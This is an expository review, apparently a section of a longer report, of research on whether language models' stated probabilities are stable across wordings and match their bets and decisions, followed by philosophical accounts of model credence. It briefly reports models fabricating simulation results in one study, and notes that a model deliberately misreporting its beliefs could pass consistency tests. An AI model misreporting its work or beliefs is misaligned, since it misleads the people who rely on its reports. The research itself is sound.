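Language models' stated probabilities mostly change with the wording, though the best evidence doesn't come from paraphrased probability questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports how often a model's answers to two versions of a question don't match. This mismatch rate fell from 17.7 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 5.7 per cent for one about seven times as large. Letting the smallest model reason before answering reduced its rate to 12.5 per cent. Part of this improvement comes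 from accuracy alone, because a model that answers both versions correctly will usually give matching answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

Larger models also tend to update more consistently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between the logarithm of a model's size and its score for agreement with Bayes' rule. However, an earlier study mentioned in the paper found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

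Reasoning and tools may matter more than model size. Filbry and colleagues gave models an invented protein-classification task with all the probabilities they needed. Without reasoning, every model tested gave the right answer a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly until it could run code. Models also made up some of the simulation results they reported.

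Newer models are not always more coherent. Across the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more accurate models also tended to be more coherent (rank correlation 0.91). But the most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. It may have been good at this particular task, and Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed tests because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials.

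Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it more sensitive to wording. The chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the original model in all of Cox and colleagues' comparisons, though the differences were small and both models are now old.

The evidence is thinnest for the kind of question the relief agency would ask. Cox and colleagues varied both the wording and the sample, but they studied trivia answers. Andrews and Sarkar repeated probability questions many times without paraphrasing them, and Filbry and colleagues' paraphrase test had only ten scenarios. To learn how much of the gap between Gemini's 3 and 10 per cent comes from sampling and how much from wording, someone would have to ask many equivalent forecasting questions dozens of times each.

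## Do a model's bets and decisions match the probabilities it states?

A relief agency could ask a language model for the probability of large-scale fighting and compare the answer with its 5 per cent break-even point. Or it could describe the costs and ask whether to stock the warehouse. If both answers come from the same credence, the model should recommend stocking when the probability it states is above 5 per cent, and not otherwise. If the answers are unrelated, the agency could not predict the model's advice from its stated probabilities, however many it collected.

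A model's decisions can test whether its varying answers are noisy readings of a single number. If a kitchen scale shows 498, 503 and 500 grams for the same bag of flour, we attribute the differences to the scale, because the bag's weight also explains other things, such as how far it stretches a spring. Any set of numbers has an average, so the average of a model's stated probabilities is little evidence of a single underlying number. It would be stronger evidence if it also predicted the model's choices.

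### Conditions that hold whatever the model values

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal and colleagues tested whether models' bets go in the same direction as their stated beliefs, and reported that the two do not match. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that this work had no formal account of when a belief and an action should correspond, which is hard to give because choices also depend on values. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, they work out what must be true if a model acts on the probability it states.

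They addressed this by looking for conditions that hold whatever the model's values are. One condition, called sufficiency, is that once you know the stated probability, the model's decision should tell you nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 50 per cent for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 50 of them. Of those it diagnoses, 70 per cent turn out to be ill, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The model's decisions distinguish patients who are more likely to be ill, even though it stated the same probability for everyone. An agent that believed 50 per cent for every patient could not produce this pattern if it cared only about its action and whether the patient is ill.

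The other condition is monotonicity, which means that choices should move steadily with the stated probability. With two options, the model should diagnose the disease at least as often when it states 60 per cent as when it states 40. Yamin and colleagues gave models three options, since they could also decline to diagnose. Let d_a be how much better option a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well, and let q_a(p) be how often the model chooses a when it states p. Then, whenever p is less than p′,

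Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

Nobody knows the values d_a for a language model, so Yamin and colleagues searched for any values that would satisfy the condition. A model violates monotonicity only if no such values exist.

They prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when its answers match those of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. "Roughly" allows for some randomness and for a pull towards a default choice. Meeting both conditions would not prove that the model believes those probabilities, since a capable model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might meet them too.

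### Sixteen failures of different sizes

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. They took heart disease cases from hospital records and diabetes cases from a US health survey. For fever and for colic in crying infants, they used probability models built by a paediatrics expert. Each task had 200 patient descriptions, each repeated five times. The models gave their probabilities and their diagnoses in separate contexts.

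All 16 model-task pairings failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each patient's condition from the stated probability, then added the decision as an input to see whether the predictions improved. The squared error fell by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 at its high setting and for DeepSeek R1, and by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Adding the decision cut the error by 22 per cent for DeepSeek R1 on heart disease, but brought no clear improvement in half of the 16 pairings.

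A model with a single credence would also fail this test if its stated probabilities were noisy measurements of that credence. Suppose its credence is 0.4 for one patient and 0.6 for another, but it states 0.5 for both, and it diagnoses anyone whose probability it puts above 0.5. It would then diagnose only the second patient, despite stating the same probability for both. The models' answers about the same patient varied with a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, so we should expect some failures of this kind. They show that a single stated probability leaves out part of what the model acts on, but the model could still have one credence behind both its stated probability and its decision.

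Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help. This is unsurprising, because changing every "50 per cent" to "40 per cent" cannot separate cases to which the model gave the same probability.

The models did better on monotonicity. In nine pairings, their choices clearly became more favourable to a diagnosis as its stated probability rose. In six more, the evidence was compatible with a weaker version of the condition, which allows the choices to change without becoming more favourable. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated it.

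Yamin and colleagues also compared their standard prompt with one that told the model it would be graded by squared error. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a model that was already stating its credence would have no reason to change its answer. For both settings of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, the answers to the two prompts typically differed by 7 to 11 percentage points, about as much as repeated answers to the standard prompt varied. For Llama 4 Scout the difference was 22 points, more than twice the variation among its repeated answers.

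Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily have coherent probabilities. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the probability a model gave for a disease equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact about the patient. The language models' errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the correct probabilities, and no language model was consistently best.

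### Bets, thresholds and costs with the same odds

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, accounted for noise by treating the stated probability as one of several imperfect signs of a hidden number, which they called a latent belief.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players try to work out from conversation which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the survey cases, it read a description of a survey experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

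For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 outputs, each in a separate prompt. Three expressed likelihood directly, as a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 were decisions between two options. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 included terms that determined how likely the event had to be to justify one option over the other.

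Those terms took three forms. The model could be told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. It could be offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. Or it could be told that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who maximises expected value would make the same decision in all three cases. A bet that wins r points with probability z and otherwise loses 1 has an expected value of rz − (1 − z), which is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1), or one third when r = 2.

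Smolin and Wilder also set r to 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent. The 19 to 1 bet has the same odds as the relief agency's decision, in which spending $1 million on stock brings a net gain of $19 million if the fighting occurs.

### The latent-belief model

Let z be the latent belief for one case, a number between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder assume that the stated probability varies around z according to a beta distribution:

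stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This distribution has an average of z, and its spread shrinks as φ grows. For each decision j, the chance of choosing the option that suits the event (screening the patient, say, or accepting the bet) also depends on z:

log odds of choosing it = α_j + β_j × log(z/(1 − z))

The constants α_j and β_j describe how a model responds to a particular prompt and are the same for every case in a domain. Since β_j must be positive, a higher latent belief always makes the model more likely to choose the option. The threshold the model actually uses is the value of z at which it is equally likely to choose the option or not, where log(z/(1 − z)) equals −α_j/β_j.

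A larger β_j means a sharper switch. If the threshold is one third and β_j is 4, a model with a latent belief of 0.2 chooses to screen about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a latent belief of 0.5 does so about 94 per cent of the time. If β_j is 1, the figures are 33 and 67 per cent.

The restrictive assumption is that all 16 outputs are independent given z, so anything the model's answers about a patient have in common must come from that one number. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the probability reports to predict the decisions, and inferred it from the decisions to predict the probability reports.

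### How well one number predicts

The tests covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions generally ranked two cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the outputs. The weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder ran a harder test by predicting decisions in a form or domain that they had left out of the fitting. For this test, they replaced the separate constants for each prompt with a shared rule based on the threshold that the terms implied. The predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance for the most capable models.

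For the best models, the stated numerical probability alone predicted decisions with more than 90 per cent of the above-chance accuracy that all the other outputs achieved together. This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability carries information about its decisions, and that one such probability is often enough to rank cases.

But these measures mostly reflect differences between cases, and one number per case can explain those differences well even if the answers to any particular question vary widely. Suppose the latent belief varies across patients with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the answers about each patient vary around it with a standard deviation of 6 points. One number per patient then accounts for 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0036), or about 92 per cent, of the variance, but two answers about the same patient could easily be 7 points apart, like Gemini's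 answers about India and Pakistan. Smolin and Wilder also kept the description of each event essentially the same while they changed the terms of the decision, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of describing the event in other words.

The prompts raise another problem, because each required the model to give its reasoning before answering. A capable model offered a bet at 2 to 1 may write down a probability, work out that the break-even point is one third, and compare the two. If so, it derives its bet from a stated probability, and the two should be expected to agree. This agreement is still useful to someone who wants consistent advice, but it is weaker evidence of a belief that exists before the model writes the number.

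Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's decisions carried information about the true outcome that was missing from its latent belief. On their scale, this extra information averaged less than 5 per cent for the most capable models. This test is easier to pass than the one GPT-5 failed, because they inferred the latent belief from all 16 outputs, including the decision being tested.

### Weaker models and the reluctance to bet

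The three forms of a decision have the same break-even point, so a model that follows instructions should switch its choice at the same latent belief in each. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this. Qwen3 32B was further from the instructed thresholds, and Gemma 3 4B was further still. Their thresholds also depended on the form of the decision, and they often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another form.

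A model might therefore state 40 per cent, screen the patient when told to do so above 33.3 per cent, and still refuse the bet at 2 to 1. The refusal could mean that the model's credence differs from the probability it stated, but Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also explain it. Someone who dislikes risk may refuse a favourable bet without any change in credence.

They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily as probabilities. Such a model may consistently rate one patient as more likely to be ill than another, while its threshold for acting depends on the question. This fits the results, and it means a user could trust a weak model's ranking of patients more than its advice about which to screen.

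### Different reasoning, different number

Most current models reason in text before they answer, and the random choice of words can send that reasoning in different directions. To measure this effect, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason through 30 cases per domain, five times per case. They then sampled five probability answers from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variance in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

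The kitchen scale would have this kind of noise if its error changed only when you switched it on. Weighing the flour ten times in one session would then not reveal the error. Similarly, asking a model for a probability many times after it has reasoned will make the answer look more stable than it is. To average over different lines of reasoning, you have to have the model reason from the beginning each time.

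The reasoning also affects what the model decides. In a larger version of the experiment, with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions from probability reports and reports from decisions. The predictions were better, sometimes substantially, when the report and the decision followed the same piece of reasoning. The reasoning therefore does more than add measurement error to the reports, because such error would not affect the decisions. Reports that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value, so all the lines of reasoning seem to share a tendency. The simplest description uses one number for the case and another for each line of reasoning about it.

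### When payoffs change the stated probability

A credence in rain should not depend on how much one would lose by getting wet. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models' probabilities stay the same when payoffs are introduced. The six models were three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the largest of the six had 12 billion parameters.

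The study's 200 cases draw on 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. In one, a 27-year-old student has failed every course so far, and the question is whether the student will drop out. The model first estimated the probability five times without being told of any decision, and the average served as its reference belief. Then, in a fresh context, it read the same facts, stated a probability again and chose whether to offer the student support. Offering support that turns out to be unnecessary costs 100, and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000. Support therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9.1 per cent.

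Some movement between the two probabilities is only sampling variation, so Yamin and colleagues estimated how much to expect from it. If σ_C is the standard deviation of a probability stated with a decision and σ_A that of one stated without, the average gap due to chance is about

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

The 5 appears because the reference belief is an average of five answers. If both standard deviations were 10 percentage points, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points. When the models answered without reasoning, the shift beyond chance was 16 to 24 points.

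The models' decisions matched their stated probabilities no better. Without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had stated in the same response. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 5 to 8 per cent for the two larger Qwen models and the largest Gemma model.

Random noise around a fixed number doesn't easily explain the shift in probabilities, at least in these small models. But the payoffs may not have caused the shift, because the prompt with a decision was also longer and worded differently, and a change of wording can move a stated probability even when nothing is at stake. A better comparison would add an equally long passage that describes a decision without payoffs. The main measure also records only the size of the shift, not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the models gave higher probabilities to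 events that would cause a loss, as fearful thinking would predict, or lower ones, as wishful thinking would.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the desired behaviour. Each example paired the model's own reference belief with the action that had the highest expected value given that belief. They did not use the correct outcomes in training, because the aim was consistency between belief and action rather than accuracy.

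Training the models to answer without reasoning cut the excess shift to between 2 and 12 points. Training them to write out the calculation reduced contradictions to fewer than 2 per cent of decisions for the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models, when the decision took a form they had seen in training. This consistency carried over well to new subjects but less well to new forms of decision. When training left out a whole class of forms, such as bets and trades, models that answered without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions.

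In another experiment, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. A model should then say what is missing and decline to choose. Without training or reasoning, the models identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93 per cent of cases.

Fine-tuning can thus make a small model's choices agree with its stated probabilities where they rarely did before. This is useful in practice, but it makes agreement weaker evidence of an underlying belief. A large model may likewise have learned in training to bet consistently with the probabilities it states, and it could do this even if it arrived at a different probability in every context.

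### Does confidence cause the choice?

A model's decisions can correlate with its probabilities without being caused by anything like confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by changing a model's internal state. They used multiple-choice questions about facts, so the study concerned the model's confidence in its own answers rather than in whether an event such as a war would happen.

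They first tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which answered 64 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. When they let it abstain and urged caution, it abstained on 57 per cent. Its confidence, measured as the recalibrated token probability of its original answer, predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. But confidence was far from a complete explanation, with a pseudo-R², a measure of fit that would be 1 for perfect prediction, of only 0.106.

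For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and on others where it preferred an answer only slightly. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two patterns while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when they pushed hardest towards low confidence, and on 7 per cent when they pushed hardest towards high confidence.

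The intervention changed the model's choices, but it is less clear that it did so by changing the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference they extracted may represent, at least in part, a tendency to abstain. They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the change in its choices.

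Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. In all four models they analysed, these ratings predicted abstention even after allowing for token probabilities, but they were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the internal representation of confidence has several dimensions and that both measures capture only part of it. The better evidence for this is the models' internal activity, which contained more information about confidence than either measure. The predictions alone do not establish it, because two imperfect measures of a single quantity can each improve a prediction.

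In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a given level. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the level reached 80 per cent. The researchers then had another model paraphrase the prompt 20 times and used the version that worked best. A change of wording can therefore alter how a model acts on its confidence, so a change in its decisions need not mean that its confidence has changed.

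### Would a credal set have looked any different?

An agent with a credal set could have produced most of these results. Suppose its range for the probability that a patient has kidney disease is 0.25 to 0.45, and it follows E-admissibility, choosing arbitrarily when the rule permits either option. It will accept the bets at 19, 9 and 4 to 1, because their thresholds are below its whole range, but its choice will vary on the bet at 2 to 1, whose threshold falls inside it. An agent with a credence of 0.35 and some noise would behave similarly. In their main study, Smolin and Wilder collected one answer per prompt for each case, and their formula treats any such variation as noise around z.

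Maximin would be easier to detect. Suppose the agent's range is 0.25 to 0.55 and it states the midpoint, 0.4. It will refuse the bet at 2 to 1, because the worst expected value of accepting is 2 × 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.25 points. But it will screen the patient if missing a case loses 2 points and unnecessary screening loses 1, because the worst expected loss is 0.75 with screening and 1.10 without. The weaker models' reluctance to bet fits this pattern, although risk aversion explains it equally well. The strongest models showed little reluctance, so they are probably not following maximin with wide ranges.

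Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two latent numbers. One still set the average stated probability, and both could affect every decision. Across all 27 combinations of model and domain, the predictions were almost exactly as good as with one number. This isn't necessarily evidence against credal sets, even though a range is also defined by two numbers.

The result counts against one version of the idea, where the width of the range varies a good deal from case to case and makes the model more cautious. It is weaker evidence if the widths hardly vary. Every kidney patient came with the same list of facts, so the amount of information may have been similar throughout. The extra number also could not easily represent wavering, because in the formula it pushes the decision on any given prompt in the same direction for every case, whereas a wide range should pull decisions towards an even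 split from either side.

The medical study came closer, because its models could decline to diagnose. An agent might decline because its range is wide, but an agent with a single credence might also decline when the probability is near the middle and a mistake would be serious. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to compare patients with the same stated probability but different amounts of evidence. Yamin and colleagues tested only whether declining predicted the outcome. They also note that their class of roughly rational agents includes some that guard against the worst of several possible utility functions, so a model could pass their tests without simply maximising expected value.

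A better design would offer both sides of the same bet, which Smolin and Wilder did not do. In one fresh context, the model could buy a $1 ticket on some claim for 40 cents, and in another it could sell the ticket at the same price. An agent with a noisy reading of one credence should buy when the reading is above 0.4 and sell when it is below, so if it refuses to buy a fraction q of the time, it should refuse to sell about 1 − q of the time. It would then refuse both in q(1 − q) of the paired trials, never more than a quarter. A model that refused both in most trials would have a gap between its buying and selling prices, as Walley's theory allows.

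A general reluctance to bet could cause the same refusals, so the researcher would need to repeat the offers with an urn whose contents the model knows. If the gap appeared only when evidence was scarce, it would be hard to explain with a single probability.

Even this design would not detect every kind of imprecision. If one agent arbitrarily picks a rate between 0.3 and 0.5 and buys or sells accordingly, and another has a credence of 0.4 but reads it with the same amount of noise, no record of their bets on that claim could distinguish them.

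### Bets with nothing at stake

De Finetti's test relies on the threat of a loss, but losing an imaginary point is no real loss to a language model. Yamin and colleagues note that experiments on people usually assume that participants want more money. They consider this kind of assumption hard to justify for a language model and doubt that a researcher can offer one a credible incentive, so their tests avoid assumptions about what the model values.

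Smolin and Wilder asked the models whether they would recommend accepting a bet described in the prompt, not whether they would take it themselves. The answers show how a model turns evidence and payoffs into advice, whether or not it has preferences of its own. The relief agency needs to know this because its own money is at stake. The answers cannot show that the model would act on its stated probability if it had something to lose.

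Hypothetical bets can still help separate credence from attitudes to risk. Smolin and Wilder fixed the possible loss at 1 point. A researcher could keep the odds at 2 to 1 and raise the stakes to a gain of $2 million and a loss of $1 million. A model that accepted the small bet but refused the large one would be giving cautious advice about money, and might have the same credence in both cases.

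## What does each account say about a model whose answers change with the wording?

A model can write "65 per cent" and give matching advice without believing anything. All three accounts represent an agent's credal state, so applying them to a language model requires some reason to think it has one.

### Do language models have credences?

Researchers often describe models as confident or unsure. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers generally mean these descriptions literally. They also argue that it is plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them may give wrong answers.

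Researchers attribute credences to models about film directors and medical facts, not only about which token comes next. This counts against reading "the model is 75 per cent confident" as shorthand for a fact about token probabilities. Keeling and Street argue against another non-literal reading, that the phrase is shorthand for any well-calibrated number a researcher can get out of the model. They say that many of these researchers want models to be honest, and so distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if the model has some confidence to report.

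On one view, researchers who attribute credences to models are talking about real mental states that help to cause behaviour. The rival view, common in economics, treats credences as constructs that a theorist derives from consistent choices. One reason given for the first view is that researchers cited models' reports and answer frequencies as evidence, not models' choices. This was a fair point in 2024, but Smolin and Wilder, and Yamin and colleagues, have since studied choices too.

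The argument that models have credences is an inference to the best explanation. A model that can find its way through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe the layout may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may manage by tracking patterns in language. Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, which suggests that the model has some attitude towards the claim. Keeling and Street point out that this attitude need not be belief, since the predictions would work just as well if the model had desires that happened to line up with the truth. An internal mark for "true" or "false" also need not come in degrees. Smolin and Wilder later found the kind of evidence of degrees that was missing: one graded number per case predicts much of what capable models decide, although those models reasoned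 in writing before they answered.

Keeling and Street question three methods of measuring a model's credences, including asking it for a probability and counting its answers over many trials. A stated probability depends partly on chance, because the software samples it. Counting answers helps with this, but the count depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature and top-p sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, so almost any model will look consistent when p is close to 0. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded is a natural choice, because it preserves the probabilities that the model learned. But they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. For example, a person who is 70 per cent sure that David Fincher directed *Fight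 Club* doesn't answer "no" three times in ten.

Token probabilities need a rule that converts them into credences. Suppose a model, asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", gives 0.70 to "Yes" and its synonyms, 0.10 to "No" and its synonyms, 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words. The usual rule rescales the "Yes" and "No" probabilities to sum to 1, which gives a credence of 0.875. But this ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent chance of writing "probably" with a 70 per cent chance of writing "Yes". Even if that problem were solved, asking "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different token probabilities, and it would be arbitrary to base the credence on one wording rather than the other.

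Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem than chance variation because it affects all three methods, and repeating the same question does not remove it. The worry about chance seems overstated, since a noisy measurement can still be informative and some models give almost the same number every time.

### What would count as a belief inside the model?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that bets or scoring rules can reveal the beliefs of a model that has nothing at stake. They propose looking inside the model instead. Researchers can read all of a model's internal activity and train a probe, a small separate program, to decode a belief from that activity.

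They set four criteria for counting what the probe finds as a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, which includes obeying the probability axioms and staying the same when someone rephrases the sentence. It should be uniform, so that one decoding method works across different subjects. The model must also use it to work out what to write. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

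Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe has found a model's representation of truth. Earlier researchers had trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes had apparently found something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. A probe could also be coherent while tracking some other property, such as being both true and easy to verify online.

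The coherence criterion applies to a model's internal representation, so a model whose written answers change with the wording doesn't automatically fail it. If researchers found a representation that stayed at 0.55 while the answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.65, and the model used it, they would have good evidence that the model had a single credence and reported it noisily. If the representation changed along with the wording, it would be hard to say what the model believed. Probes are difficult to validate on forecasts because nobody knows the right answers in advance. A researcher would have to validate the probe on settled facts and then trust that it also worked for claims about the future, which is one reason uniformity matters.

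### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Internal structure matters much less under interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and they explain that behaviour best. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares this view with dispositionalism, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Both views, like Mahtani's account, depend on how an agent would act in a range of situations. But an interpretationist looks for the attitudes that make the best overall sense of the agent and can discount a stray answer, whereas Mahtani's mega-set includes the agent's choices in every relevant scenario.

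Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss behaviour that seems to call for explanation in terms of beliefs, desires or intentions. If a model only transmits what people have written, as a library does, it is hard to explain how it can make up a new name and use it to refer to something new, but this is easier to explain if the model has intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the code has a bug and wants to fix it.

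In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe sceptics, who regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, and fictionalists, who could accept it as a useful pretence. The sceptics often argue that a model merely predicts text. Millière and Buckner reply that describing what a system's training rewarded does not fully describe what the system does. Fictionalism is harder to dismiss, but it leaves the comparison of the three accounts largely intact, because a fictionalist can still ask which pretence best predicts a model's behaviour.

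Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as serving one set of goals. One reply is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't report its beliefs. This could explain a change in probability when the model can tell from the wording what the user hopes to hear. It is a less plausible explanation when the probability changes between "at least 1,000 deaths" and "a death toll that reaches four figures".

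The amount of instability also matters. A model whose probabilities for some claim always fall between 0.45 and 0.65 may still reliably buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true when it costs 20 cents, and refuse it at 90 cents. An interpretationist can attribute a rough credence to that model, but would have much less basis for doing so if its answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

### Whose credence is it?

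Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply to the problem of instability is that each session with a model involves a different agent. The agent in a poetry session and the agent in a chess session may have different goals, and each may be easy to understand on its own. If so, the answers 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 from three sessions could be the precise credences of three agents, who disagree as three human forecasters might.

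Treating each session as a separate agent would rescue the orthodox Bayesian view too easily, since it could explain any amount of disagreement between sessions. It also changes the dispositional account less than one might expect. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, every new conversation begins with the model in the same state. A session that gave 0.45 would therefore have given something like 0.65 if the user had typed the other wording. So even if each session is a separate agent, it has all three dispositions before the user asks the question.

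One could instead attribute the credence to the weights, the numbers that training fixes and all sessions share. The three answers then come from one agent, and an account of its credal state has to fit all three. But the weights produce answers only when someone runs the model on a particular text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights would store lasting representations, while the activity a prompt produces would contain the representations in use at that moment. On this view, the weights may determine how the model would answer each wording without containing a single number for the claim.

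The credences could also belong to a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the credences are the Assistant's, the answers a model gives while playing a pessimistic general in a story are not evidence of them. This fits Isaiah Andrews's decision to test coherence only within one role. But rewording a question might also change the character slightly, for example if one version reads like a tabloid and the other like an insurance form.

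For a user deciding how far to trust an answer, the most useful choice of agent is probably the weights together with the usual Assistant. They persist from one conversation to the next, so the user can learn something about them by asking again.

### Is a fresh context a new scenario?

Mahtani's account in *The Dispositional Account of Credence* concerns human agents, not language models. It extends fairly naturally to models if we treat each fresh context as a scenario. The model then has no earlier bets to take into account, so it could give a claim a credence of 0.45 in one context and 0.65 in another without being irrational. Within a single context, its earlier answers are available to it, so its answers should be consistent with each other.

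In one respect the account suits models better than people. A researcher can run a model on the same prompt a thousand times and record the rates it names, whereas the rates a person would have named on another whim stay hypothetical. But a credence that varied at temperature 1 could come out as perfectly precise at temperature 0, so the account has to treat the temperature as part of the agent or fix one setting at which to describe the model.

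A change of wording can also disturb the evidence, preferences or rationality that Mahtani holds constant across scenarios.

The wording may be evidence, as when a phrase suggests that the person asking has heard bad news. The model's bets in the two contexts are then based on different evidence, so a difference between them doesn't reveal an unstable credence. It is less clear whether the evidence differs when only the model's reasoning does. If a model thinks about troop movements in one context and past ceasefires in another, one could say that its evidence is the same in both, because everything it recalled was already in its weights, or that it has different evidence available when it names its rate. Mahtani's account was not designed to settle this question, which matters because differences in reasoning produced about half of the variation in one of Smolin and Wilder's experiments.

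If the model has preferences, a simple paraphrase is less likely to change them. They may well change if the new wording also assigns the model a role or a goal.

Rationality is the hardest to hold constant. An irrelevant remark about coffee made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. One might exclude such contexts for the same reason that Mahtani excludes the rates you would name when drunk, but this requires an independent test of whether the wording impairs the model. Without one, we could exclude a context whenever we dislike the answer, and the account could fit any behaviour. For example, a researcher could test a style of wording by using it for questions with known answers and seeing whether the model makes more mistakes.

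Mahtani's standard allows conflict between scenarios, so a model can be rational even if it gives 0.65 in one context and 0.45 in another. But a trader who buys at 0.65 and sells at 0.45 is certain to lose money, and the standard doesn't excuse the trader, who made both bets with full knowledge of each.

### Do two wordings offer the same bet?

Different wordings are not always ways of asking about the same claim, although they have been treated that way so far. Someone can be certain that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and doubt that Mary Ann Evans did, because they don't know that the two names belong to the same woman. Mahtani's book *The Objects of Credence* is about how credences can depend on the way a thing is described.

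A note in *The Dispositional Account of Credence* raises the related question of whether a credence function can give P and "not not-P" different values. The answer depends on whether they count as the same claim, which depends on how finely the framework divides up the possibilities. The paper leaves the question open. On a fine enough division, "at least 1,000 deaths" and "a death toll that reaches four figures" could be different claims, and a model that always gave one 0.45 and the other 0.65 could have two stable credences.

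This defence works for orthodox Bayesians and imprecise probabilists only if the model is not certain that the descriptions are equivalent. Once it is certain, its credences under those descriptions must match, for the same reason that P and HEADS had to match in the case of White's coin.

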